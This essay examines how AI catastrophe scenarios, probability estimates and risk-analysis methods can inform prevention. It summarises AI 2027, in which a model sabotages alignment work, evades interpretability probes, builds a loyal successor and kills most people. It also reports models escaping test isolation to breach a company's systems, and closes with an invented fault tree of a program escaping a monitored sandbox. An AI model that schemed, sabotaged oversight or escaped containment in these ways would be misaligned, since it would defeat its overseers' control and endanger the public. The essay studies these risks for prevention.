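# Can AI catastrophe scenarios that are plausible but not inevitable guide prevention?

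## The scenarios and the dispute about them

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could lead to disaster for a whole society or for humanity. People who write such scenarios usually want to prevent what they describe, and many do not claim that it will happen. Governments, companies and voters then have to decide how much weight to give a scenario when they choose what to prevent first. This problem reached a very large public in September 2026.

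TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that on 8 September Jacob Coxon announced he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views.

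According to NDTV, Coxon wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining how software would kill everyone, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

Many commentators saw Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as fear-based marketing by a company about to go public. Axios explained the shock differently, saying that "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug and find it far too high. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the companies recruit.

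Computer security specialists disagreed with Coxon about a more specific question, which was where to start. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test had got past the controls meant to isolate them and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said that this incident helped spur him to speak. Hall (2026) interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg said that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable with the familiar methods, because defenders developed them against human attackers and thousands of coordinated agents are a different opponent. There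 is hardly any dispute about the facts of the break-in, but people can use it to support different first steps, depending on the larger story in which they place it.

Americans' answers to poll questions about AI and extinction depend a good deal on the wording. In mid-September about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33% saw a "high" risk of extinction, compared with 73% for the hacking of secure systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs, as The Pulse of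 NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported in October. These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about a small chance of it. Respondents also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Coxon's claim was narrower than much of the alarm around it. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reported two days after his announcement that he considers AI safe to use today. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that if the industry stays on its current path, loss of control is the more likely outcome and could lead to extinction. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) also reports that he wants the leading companies to slow down so that researchers have time to work on controlling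 the models.

### Terms

A *scenario* is a description of a course of events, with a reason for each step. Its author may or may not claim that it is likely. A *forecast* is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a stated time. Hubinger made a forecast because he named an event, a probability and a period.

Coxon made a *conditional claim* to the council, a claim about what happens if something else happens first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, made a similar one. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) without more robust alignment, but he says only that most people "could die" if that happens. A conditional claim can be true even if the disaster never happens, because the condition may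 never be met, which is usually what the person making the claim hopes.

*Extinction* is the death of every human. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, so a world where people survive but can never again direct their own future may count as one.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals an AI system in effect pursues and the goals its makers intended. It requires no malice. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and the resulting system can have goals to which people are only an obstacle.

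*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that speakers mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has given 10% to 20% for extinction, though he says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within the next ten years. These estimates measure different things, so it makes little sense to average them or to rank the speakers by them.

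### Three scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the well-known scenarios. Published on 3 April 2025, it follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

OpenBrain focuses on AI systems that speed up AI research. By early 2026 its researchers make algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI help, and the gain compounds. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a Chinese rival stays close behind from then on. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

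Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the graders could check its honesty only in a fairly narrow range of cases. When the company's researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed system had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging the topics of deception and takeover, but the probes also raise false alarms, and each anomaly alone could have an innocent explanation. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to choose between going on with Agent-4 and returning to a weaker system that people can understand better. The Chinese rival is two months behind. This decision is the *branch point* between the scenario's two endings.

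In the *race ending*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and the American government and armed forces come to depend on that successor for advice, weapons and industrial planning, while robot factories multiply. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival systems with a joint one, but it serves the aims of the two misaligned systems that designed it. In mid-2030 the joint system decides that people are in the way, kills most of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors.

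In the *slowdown ending*, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design whose written reasoning humans can monitor, and uses it to build a superintelligence that does what its overseers intend. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, those overseers are a small committee of company leaders and officials, who now hold power over the fate of humanity and happen to use it largely well. This ending avoids misalignment in the American AI, but a few people could still have seized total control.

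In the second scenario, a person or group uses AI to help cause a pandemic, which requires no misaligned system. Participants whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January said AI could contribute in two ways. General-purpose language models may give more people, including malicious ones, access to relevant knowledge, and specialised biological tools may raise the limit of what already skilled people can do. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also outlined an attack of this kind, which humans would oversee and carry out. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI would remove the main obstacles. He told CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News, that designs for chemical weapons are already public and that laws, policing and control of supplies keep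 such weapons rare. His point counts against the idea that knowledge is the only barrier, and it implies that the outcome depends on whether the other barriers hold. A severe pandemic could be an enormous catastrophe without coming near extinction.

The third scenario is a gradual loss of human control, with no single disaster and no clear moment when control passes. Companies, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems decide faster and better and because organisations that refuse fall behind those that accept. People still formally approve the decisions, but after some years they no longer understand enough to overrule the systems' advice, and the economy cannot run without it. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether people could still take the decisions back and on what the systems do with them. Part of the race ending follows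 this pattern, since by 2029 leaders still lead in name and life is comfortable. Without the killing in 2030, that ending would be close to the third scenario. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a related outcome, a "false utopia" in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* claimed

The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story a "best guess" and says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." But it also calls the story "one of many possible futures" and describes predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task, worth attempting for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but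 their median estimates, the dates they thought it equally likely to arrive before or after, were somewhat later. In a note that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo wrote that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare".

Kokotajlo told Sun in *daniel kokotaljo* that most fiction tries to entertain or prove a point, whereas his group tried to guess what would actually happen. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

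Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave the fullest account of the method in an August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as whether the AI becomes misaligned and how involved the government gets, they wrote what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the exact goals the AI ends up with.

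A scenario built by choosing the most likely event at every step would be too calm as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. The best guess for any given month is that nothing strange happens, but over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably still has too few wild events.

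He gave Filan several reasons for the two endings. With a single ending, readers might have thought the authors more confident than they were. The team also wanted to see what success would look like. They tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if alignment took much longer than a few months of delay, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the ending they did publish, humanity is luckier than it should be. Their difficulty writing the longer-delay ending is evidence about how they picture the world, not direct evidence about the world, but it does suggest that rival states need a way to slow down for longer.

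The authors say they recommend neither ending. Their advice came separately, in July 2026, when they called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### The question in dispute

Some people who expect the worst put little weight on scenarios. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome but considers the details unimportant, because a system that improves itself without human help would find methods that nobody has imagined. If he is right, Coxon's difficulty in naming a scenario is not evidence against the danger. But his argument also gives critics very little to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News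 that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, and Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". A detailed scenario partly answers their objection, since people can check some of its steps long before the end, but the detail that makes this possible includes particulars that its writers think improbable.

Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, sounds more certain than the text he helped write. Asked whether he doubted that the current path leads to superintelligence, he replied, "It's going to happen unless we take deliberate steps to stop it." Even this claim is conditional, and the condition is the part that matters for policy. What can a scenario tell us about prevention if its authors do not say it will happen?

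Supporters of scenarios, such as Lifland, argue that a concrete story gives people something definite to dispute and helps those who accept it set priorities. Critics such as Xing argue that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences, which an imagined sequence of events does not provide. Others think people will act only if they believe a catastrophe is inevitable, so an author who calls it merely plausible removes the only belief that might have moved them to act.

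## Possible, plausible, probable and inevitable

People who argue about AI catastrophe describe it as possible, plausible, probable or inevitable, and many disputes come from switching between these words.

*Possible* is the weakest of the four terms. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. Part of the case for worrying about superintelligence shows only that it is physically possible. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, sets out the argument that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, just as none prevented aircraft or rockets. Someone who accepts this argument should put the probability of superintelligence above zero. But the argument gives no basis for a more specific estimate, and the laws of physics also permit a lasting worldwide ban on building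 superintelligence.

In everyday use, *plausible* sets a higher standard than *possible*. An event is plausible if someone can give a reason for each step towards it and no known fact rules a step out. A scenario that meets this standard is worth examining, but incompatible scenarios can all meet it. The two endings of *AI 2027* cannot both happen, yet a reader may still find both plausible. So a government can't use plausibility in this sense to choose which of them to prepare for.

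In everyday speech, *probable* usually means more likely than not, so a 10% chance of extinction is improbable. The technical sense has no such threshold, and every event has a probability between 0 and 1. An improbable event may still be worth guarding against, depending on how much harm it would do and how burdensome the precautions would be.

An *inevitable* event happens whatever anyone does. If an AI catastrophe were inevitable, people could at most delay it. Borretti objects in *On Inevitability* that the word covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen over that long a period. In that sense, thermodynamics alone makes human extinction inevitable. Suppose some disaster has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once is more than 99.99% over ten thousand years, but only about 1% over the next ten. Someone who calls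 this disaster inevitable can therefore agree with someone who calls it very unlikely this decade. Borretti is criticizing the argument that machines will overtake humans eventually, so we might as well build them now. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a delay of a century could be worth a great deal to the people who live during it.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also does not show how much the speaker knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

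Lohn gives three answers because he thinks the question combines three different things. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. You know of one face with a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after you subtract the evidence against the claim. Two faces certainly lack a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you want a probability, you can estimate 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

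That last estimate assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. This is reasonable for a die that someone has turned over at random but doubtful for AI, because the systems people have observed so far are weaker than the ones the warnings are about.

Risk analysts call the randomness of a die roll *aleatoric uncertainty* and ignorance about the die's faces *epistemic uncertainty*. Break-ins to computer systems happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, so methods designed for randomness work fairly well on them. Lohn thinks uncertainty about existential risk from AI will be mostly epistemic for some time. One of his examples is an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Although that rate was measured, experts still don't know how real crises will develop or how far leaders will defer to a machine's advice.

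To keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, Lohn proposes that an expert give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For a star on the die the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is then C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, which is the same as C + I. To get a probability he ignores the ignorance and takes the share of the remaining evidence that favours catastrophe:

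p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, as before.

Suppose two experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and claims to know everything relevant, like someone who has seen all the faces of a four-sided die and found one star. Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. The second has the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula again gives a probability of 0.25, but Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997, because this expert has almost no evidence and can rule out almost nothing.

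A policymaker who hears "25%" from both experts should respond differently to each. Research will not help the first expert much, so the money is better spent on reducing the hazard or preparing for it. The second expert's figure could change greatly with a little evidence. If a study moved 0.01 from ignorance to certainty of no catastrophe, the probability would fall from 0.25 to about 0.07, and if it moved the 0.01 to certainty of catastrophe instead, the probability would rise to about 0.79. In the first expert's triplet, shifting 0.01 from one side to the other changes the probability only to 0.24 or 0.26.

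Oddly, the formula gives a probability of 1 whenever N is zero and C is not, however little the expert knows. For instance, it converts the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] into certainty of catastrophe, even though the expert is three-quarters ignorant. Lohn includes this triplet as one possible meaning of "25%", for an expert who says "probability" but is reporting Belief. If C and N are both zero, the formula gives no answer. An analyst could instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would leave the first expert's probability at 0.25 and raise the second's to about 0.5. So the two experts agree partly because of how Lohn converts triplets into probabilities, though they differ in what they know whichever conversion is used.

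Triplets can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. Lohn shows that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked those forecasters for triplets. He thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too. Still, the figures of 10% and 20% that reached the public in September, as Axios described, came without the other two numbers, so listeners could not tell how much evidence for or against catastrophe lay behind them.

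### Combining the experts

Policymakers usually hear from more than one expert. Lohn works through a hypothetical case in which expert A is 15% confident of catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own Belief.

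If the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29, which gives about [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under both rules, Belief is far below what A or B said, because each expert counts as an independent source of evidence against catastrophe.

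Both rules assume that the sources are independent. Two experts who have read the same papers on AI risk are not independent, so for them Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which works more like an average. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the two experts' figures for each entry, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In a third version of the case, the analyst reads the remainders as certainty of no catastrophe but considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst therefore multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance. A becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

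| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
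| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

From the same two opening statements, Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32 and Plausibility from 0.042 to 1. This is a serious weakness if the method is meant to produce a number to act on. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and says that no rule is always the right one. He also concedes that experts who give triplets are still trying to quantify the unknowable. Their triplets may be less accurate than their probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claim. He sees no good way to find out and hopes that catastrophes stay too rare to provide the data.

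He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This modest recommendation doesn't depend on any of the combination rules, and it seems worth following even for someone who never calculates a triplet.

### Will happen, will happen if, will happen unless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Many readers know it as the book that says AI will kill everyone. To see what it does say, it helps to give names to three claims:

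- The *flat claim*: catastrophe will happen.
- The *current-path claim*: catastrophe will happen if nothing changes.
- The *machine claim*: catastrophe will happen if someone builds a certain machine.

The book's central claim, in a sentence Lawfare quotes in full, is that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The sentence states this outcome without hedging, but it does not claim that anyone will build such a system.

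Other people have restated the argument in the other two forms. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the authors argue that the current trajectory will kill everyone. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, likewise makes the danger depend on companies continuing on their current path. Reason magazine's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, attributes to the authors the flat claim that research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and that the machines will inevitably kill everyone.

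The current-path claim follows from the machine claim only if the current path leads to the machine. Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* believes it does, but many people who fear superintelligence in principle do not. The flat claim also requires that nobody will leave the path. Soares plainly hopes someone will, since he argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he draws a comparison with an aeroplane that has no landing gear. Anyone who tries to fly in it will crash and die, but people can choose not to board.

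Soares says flatly that extinction is the most likely outcome, but this is a weaker claim than the book's sentence. Judging by both statements, he seems to think that the machine would almost certainly kill everyone and that people will probably build it.

The arithmetic makes the relation between the claims clearer. Let B be the event that someone builds the machine by some date, and C the event that an AI catastrophe happens by then. (C is now an event, no longer the first entry in Lohn's triplet.) The *law of total probability* says:

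P(C) = P(B) × P(C|B) + P(not B) × P(C|not B)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a believer in the book puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.95 if someone builds the machine, written P(C|B), and at 0.02 if no one does, written P(C|not B), because AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. The believer gives the world an even chance of staying on its current path. The chance that someone builds the machine is 0.8 if the world stays on that path and 0.1 if it changes course.

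Overall, P(B) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so P(C) is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.02, or about 0.44. If nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76. A person with consistent opinions can therefore answer 95%, 76% or 44%, depending on which claim the question is about. If the believer became confident that governments would change course, the 44% could fall below 12% while the 95% stayed the same.

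Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he says that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given what people do. He adds that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work. The post recommends at least separating the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the probability of doom all things considered, since how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions. A compilation from Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, similarly cautions about comparing published figures, because their conditions vary.

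To illustrate his point about equal numbers, suppose a second person is almost sure that someone will build the machine, with P(B) at 0.95, but puts P(C|B) at only 0.46. With the same 0.02 for other causes, this person's P(C) is also about 0.44. By the believer's estimates, lowering P(B) by ten percentage points reduces the risk by 9.3 points, while lowering P(C|B) by the same amount reduces it by 4.5. For the other person, the reductions are 4.4 and 9.5 points. Although they have the same p(doom), the believer should want a ban and the other person should want safer machines.

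A conditional probability is not always a good guide to what happens when someone deliberately changes the condition. A world that lacks superintelligence because it proved too hard to build may be calmer than one that lacks it because rival powers are enforcing a ban, so 0.02 might be too low for the second world. The estimates also depend on how B is defined. A commenter on the forum post objects that developers will no longer use present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so an estimate that assumes those techniques could greatly overstate the real danger. A superintelligence built with new methods falls under "not B", and 0.02 would then need a separate justification. The commenter also expects people to keep quoting the conditional figure as if it described the current trajectory, much as reviewers have done with the book.

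None of this shows that the machine claim is true. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They have an interest in the matter, since they founded an AI company, Mechanize, and write partly in answer to people who say their work will destroy the world. But their objection does address P(C|B), which is the claim the book makes. The possibility that humanity might never build the machine is no objection to that claim, and Soares would welcome that outcome.

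### The most likely story and the median date

Dates can also cause confusion. Readers of *AI 2027* pointed out that its story reaches superhuman AI sooner than its authors' median forecasts, but this isn't necessarily an exaggeration or a mistake.

Part of the explanation is the shape of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of such a system a 5% chance in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because a technology can arrive only so early but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

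The gap can appear even without a long tail, because a story has to follow one path. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time and a 40% chance of causing a year's delay, independently of the others. The most likely storyline is that every stage finishes on time, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. A storyline with a delay at one particular stage has a probability of about 5.2%, and storylines with more delays are less likely. But there are five ways to have one delay and ten ways to have two, and the median outcome is two delays. An author who writes down the most likely event at every stage therefore produces a story that finishes two years ahead of the median forecast.

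A best-guess story leaves out Eli Lifland's strange events in the same way. Most delays are surprises of that sort, such as a flood at a chip factory, a method that stops working, or a court that intervenes. Nobody can predict which will happen, so the story includes none of them.

So a forecaster can consistently tell a story that ends in 2027 and forecast a later date, but this makes the forecast harder to test. With the invented figures above, there is a 77% chance that the system has not arrived by the end of 2027, so its absence then would count only slightly against the forecaster. Authors who publish a modal storyline should publish the spread of dates beside it, because critics need that spread to test the forecast.

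Prevention may need to be planned around a date other than the most likely year or the median. For example, a government that needs three years to build a safeguard might care most about the 23% chance that the system arrives by the end of 2027.

### Two bad inferences

An event with a 99% probability is not inevitable, so showing that a catastrophe isn't inevitable doesn't show that it is unlikely. People often offer reassurance that relies on this inference, though few would state it outright. In Soares's comparison, the engineers admit that the plane has no landing gear, plan to build some during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of success. By their estimate, a crash is not inevitable, but one flight in five like this one will kill everyone on board.

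A subtler version is to show that people could stop the catastrophe and conclude that they will. Whether they will depends on whether anyone with the power to stop it acts in time.

Weak evidence for catastrophe lowers C in the triplet without raising N. Lohn points out that being 17% confident of a star does not make you 83% confident that there will be no star, because several hidden faces could have one. If Barnett and colleagues are right that the book provides too little evidence, a reader should shift some confidence in catastrophe to ignorance, and would need separate evidence of safety before calling catastrophe unlikely.

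It is also a mistake to reject an outcome because each route to it is improbable. The book contains an extinction story, which the online supplement *Resources for Part II* says "isn't a prediction". The supplement accepts that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely as the choices accumulate, but argues that the outcome can be more predictable than the pathway when many paths lead to the same place. This is arithmetically correct, since a hundred mutually exclusive paths with a probability of 0.5% each add up to 50%. The dispute is about whether so many paths do lead to extinction, which one story cannot establish.

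The opposite error is to treat "cannot be ruled out" as "likely". In Lohn's terms, an expert who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so the Plausibility of catastrophe is 1, and so is the Plausibility of no catastrophe. A high Plausibility can therefore mean that the danger is real or only that nobody has investigated it. Lohn notes that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and that these could motivate more aggressive policy. He presents this as a merit of the method, but it is also a risk, because a minister who hears "99.7% plausible" is quite likely to remember it as a probability.

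The argument over engineered viruses shows how the two sides can address different questions. Larsen told CNN, in the article that Scripps News carried, that he finds it very easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing one. Being easy to imagine is a reason to call the event possible, perhaps plausible. Eric Xing replied that biological parts come together only when the sequence, temperature, order and environment are all right, and that a design would more likely fail than work. That is evidence against this route, at least for an AI no better at biology than present researchers.

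Soares's appeal to methods that nobody has imagined responds to obstacles like these. If it succeeds, it replaces evidence against catastrophe with ignorance, which raises Plausibility but not Belief. To reach "most likely", he also needs an argument that raises Belief. He argues that escaped systems with almost any goal would benefit from running more computers, and that if they did not care about people, they would have no reason to keep the planet habitable. His critics should examine this argument, because listing the difficulties of virology doesn't refute his conclusion.

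Someone can avoid both errors and still favour precautions. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, does so in an endorsement of the book, which appears in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of its online supplement. He is sceptical that the current path leads to human extinction, but he allows that this may be a failure of his imagination and supports prudent steps against the worst case. Even if extinction is unlikely, his position holds as long as the steps are easy enough, or the possible loss is large enough, to make them worth taking.

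## Scenarios as parts of a risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have long planned against accidents that they do not expect to happen, so they have had to decide how to use scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that asking about the risk of a course of action means asking three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario is an answer to the first question.

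An answer to all three is a *triplet* (s, p, x), in which s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

(These triplets are unrelated to Lohn's [C, N, I].)

An analyst can list a scenario without believing that it will happen. Its probability has its own column, where the analyst can write 0.3 or 0.000001 and later change the number without rewriting the scenario. Kaplan and Garrick call a list without that column, made up only of the pairs (s, x), a *hazard*. Their example is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat and much less so in a liner. The race ending of *AI 2027* provides one such pair, a course of events and its consequence, the death of everyone. A government can use this pair in a risk analysis but has to find the probability somewhere else.

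Analysts sometimes choose scenarios without regard to probability. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand define the worst-case accident scenario as the most harmful one that is physically possible, however unlikely. Their worst *credible* scenario is the most harmful one that people consider plausible.

Many people shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the usual version, which multiplies an event's yearly probability by its damage in euros to get an expected loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading. Losing one life for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 both come to one expected death, though few people would treat them alike. The two prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

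Suppose three mutually exclusive scenarios would kill 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The probability is 0.111 for at least 10 deaths, 0.011 for at least 1,000, and 0.001 for 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, and the least likely scenario accounts for 100 of them. An analyst who excluded that scenario as too unlikely would leave out most of the expected deaths.

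Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which people can hold about an event that has never occurred. They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. An analyst who is unsure how often a scenario would occur can replace p with a curve that gives a probability to each possible frequency. This separates an estimate from the knowledge behind it, as Lohn's Belief and Plausibility do.

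### Event trees and fault trees

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommends that analysts first describe the *as-planned scenario*, in which everything works. Every accident scenario leaves that path at some *initiating event* and continues to an *end state*. An *event tree* branches forwards from the initiating event, while a *fault tree* works backwards from a bad end state to the combinations of failures that would produce it.

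Here is an invented example. A company tests an AI model on isolated computers, and the plan is that programs written by the model stay there. The initiating event is that one of these programs reaches an outside network. The event tree then branches on three questions:

1. Does the automatic monitor notice? (Yes, with probability 0.9.)
2. If so, do staff cut the connection in time? (Yes, 0.9.)
3. If nobody stops the program, does the organisation it damages have working backups? (Yes, 0.8.)

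The chance that the monitor detects the program and staff act in time, with no damage, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other 0.19 divides into 0.152 for a short interruption, where backups exist, and 0.038 for a lasting loss of data. All of these probabilities are conditional on a program getting out, and the event tree does not include the probability of that happening.

The company needs a fault tree for that. Its *top event*, the outcome to explain, is that a program damages an outside system. This happens only if a program gets out and nobody stops it, so an AND gate joins those two events.

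A program can get out in either of two ways, so an OR gate joins these. One way is over the test network, which requires a live internet link (L) and also either a wrong firewall rule (F) or a flaw in the isolation software that the model can exploit (V). The other way is that an employee runs the program on an ordinary office computer (E). Nobody stops it if the monitor misses it (M) or if staff react too late (S). As a formula, the top event is

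[(L and (F or V)) or E] and (M or S)

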